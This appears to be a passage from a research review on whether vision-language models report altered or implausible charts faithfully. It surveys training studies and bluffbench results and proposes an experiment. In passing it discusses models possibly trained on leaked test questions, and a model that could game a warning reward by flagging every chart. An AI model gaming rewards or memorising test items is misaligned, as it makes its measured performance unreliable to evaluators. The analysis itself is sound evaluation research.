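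Ye's points had arbitrary positions, so no prior conflicted with the picture. Alam (2026), in *Beyond Perception Errors*, tested whether training helps when priors are strong. He trained two models to count legs on simple computer-drawn birds and four-legged animals, then tested them on the altered animals in VLMBias, such as the five-legged dogs. Both models scored 0% before training and between 22% and 35% afterwards, depending on the model and training method. They improved less, and less consistently, on logos, flags and other subjects.

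*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports a larger improvement that is harder to interpret. Reinforcement learning on pairs of ordinary and altered VLMBias pictures raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 11.6% to 65.2%. But the training set consisted of about 300 pictures with 30 slightly changed copies of each, and the paper doesn't describe a separate test set. The model could have memorized the answers for particular pictures, such as one of a three-legged ostrich, without getting better at counting.

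Their analysis of untrained models gives a better reason for optimism. In half of the cases where the 3-billion-parameter model gave the usual count, a classifier could confidently recover the altered count from one of the model's middle layers. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the figure was 62%. At least in those cases, training may only need to make the model use information it already has.

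### Did these methods correct belief-driven errors about charts?

None of these studies tested its trained models on charts that contradict strong beliefs.

| Study | Training material | Tested on charts or plots? | Tested against strong priors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bao and colleagues | Edited synthetic charts | Yes | No |
| Yu and colleagues | General picture questions | Not specifically | No |
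| Ye and colleagues | Coordinate plots | Yes | No |
| Alam | Drawings of animals | No | Yes, with new pictures |
| Zhou and colleagues | VLMBias pictures | No | Only on the benchmark used for training |

Better scores on ordinary chart questions can't show whether a model has become more faithful to the charts. In the 100-chart example, a model that stopped reading the charts and answered from memory would raise its score from 90 to 97 while becoming less faithful. Answering from memory is unlikely to explain ChartCF's gain on CharXiv, because few models could answer questions about the details of a scientific figure that way. The trained models probably read charts better, which should also help somewhat when a chart conflicts with a prior. How much is unknown, but Bao and colleagues could find out by running the CVLAT before and after training.

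### Why did bluffbench scores rise in 2026?

The best score on bluffbench's altered famous datasets rose from 9% to 73%, and none of these methods is known to have contributed. Better vision could account for much of the rise. Posit concluded that the early failures were not a vision problem, because the models read neutral plots well, but by Bayes' rule a small improvement in reading can be enough to outweigh a strong prior.

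More reasoning before answering is another possible explanation, since the leading models ran at medium or high reasoning settings. But reasoning alone seems insufficient, because it didn't help Claude Opus 4.5 with the famous datasets and closed only a small part of the gap in *CounterCount*. Newer models may have learned to reason about pictures more usefully, for example by checking the points before naming the trend, but we can't tell this from the scores.

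Companies also train models to work as agents, and an agent that ignores an unexpected result will often fail its task. This training could teach a model to pay attention to unexpected results in general, which would fit Posit's finding that the newer models noticed tampered data even in long sessions. But Ye's experiment with captions is a reason for doubt, because an agent that can get the answer from printed numbers has little need to read the plot.

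Finally, the newer models may have trained on the test, as Posit suspected. But GPT-5.2 scored 33% and came out only weeks after Couch and Altman published the test, so leaked questions are unlikely to explain that first improvement. However, that improvement is based on just 11 correct answers. Memorised answers also can't explain why later models passed Posit's unpublished variations.

The rise seems most likely to have come mainly from better vision and from training that makes models respond to unexpected results, with leaked questions playing a smaller part, but the evidence for this is indirect. Posit's newsletter on the rise cites no explanation from a developer, and companies with closed models generally don't disclose enough about their training data to show whether it included bluffbench, altered charts or data-analysis sessions. Those companies could test the explanations by giving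 new altered plots to versions of a model saved before and after each stage of training.

### A model that accepts any chart

Training on altered charts could teach a model to report implausible data without comment. In ChartCF, the right answer is always the one in the chart, however strange the chart is, so this training, like the chart-first prompt, gives a model no reason to mention that the data look wrong.

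Alam's experiments with board games show that training a model on one kind of case can make it worse at another. He gave models pictures of finished games and asked who had won, under either the normal rule or a reversed one, such as noughts and crosses where three in a row loses. Training on one rule improved accuracy with that rule but reduced it with the other. Training on both rules in two games improved accuracy with both rules in two new games. By analogy, a model trained mostly on surprising charts might learn to expect surprises, so its training would need to include ordinary charts as well.

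Ye and colleagues found that such a mixture can work. When one third of the training questions used their special plots and the rest were ordinary, the model gained more than 80% as much as it did when trained only on special plots. Its accuracy on ordinary questions was 51.9%, about the same as the untrained model's 50.9%, whereas training only on special plots lowered it to 41.9%.

A mixture protects ordinary accuracy, but it doesn't teach a model to flag bad data. To teach that, the training would have to reward correct descriptions and justified warnings separately. It would also have to penalise false warnings, or the model could earn the warning reward by flagging every chart.

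### An experiment that would check for the cost

Qwen3-VL-32B would be a good model to start with, because it often gave the known fact on the CVLAT even though it could read most of the charts. Researchers could train three copies for the same number of steps:

- The first copy trains on ordinary charts.
- The second also gets pairs in which one chart contradicts a well-known fact, and earns a reward only for reading each chart correctly.
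- The third gets the same material plus charts with data errors, and also earns a reward for justified warnings.

A fourth copy could get the same training as the second, but with grey images, to show how much of any gain came from learning to use the pictures.

The researchers would train on bar and line charts and test on scatter plots, stacked area charts and maps about different facts. They could generate new data for each test with the approach of Jiang and colleagues, whose programs change a chart's rankings or trends rather than just adding small random variations. They would also need the CVLAT's two controls, which are anonymised charts and questions without charts. Tests on ordinary and altered photographs, such as those in *CounterCount*, would show whether the training also helped with images other than charts.

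The researchers could collect real data errors that analysts had found and corrected, such as swapped columns or a stuck sensor. They could pair each faulty chart with one drawn from the corrected data, which would let them count false warnings. The test would also need charts that are surprising but true. A model can't always tell these from faulty ones, so the best response to both may be to report the pattern and suggest checking the data.

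The model would describe each chart in its own words, without being given any hint that something might be wrong. Graders would score the description and the warning separately, and people would check a sample of the grades. With 200 different charts of each kind, a score of 50% would have an uncertainty of about plus or minus 7 points, far less than with bluffbench's 11 plots of famous data.

The table shows how three kinds of model would respond.

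| Test chart | Faithful model | Model that accepts any chart | Model that expects tricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | Reports the trend | Reports the trend | Reports the trend but often adds a false warning |
| Surprising but true data | Reports the trend and suggests a check | Reports the trend without comment | Reports the trend but calls it an error |
| Faulty data | Reports the pattern and questions the data | Reports the pattern without comment | Reports the pattern and calls it an error |

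Comparing the second copy with the untrained model on the faulty charts would be most informative. If the second copy described more of them correctly but questioned fewer, training on altered pairs would have made it better at reading charts but worse at noticing bad data. The third copy would then show whether rewarding warnings can prevent that decline without causing too many false alarms.
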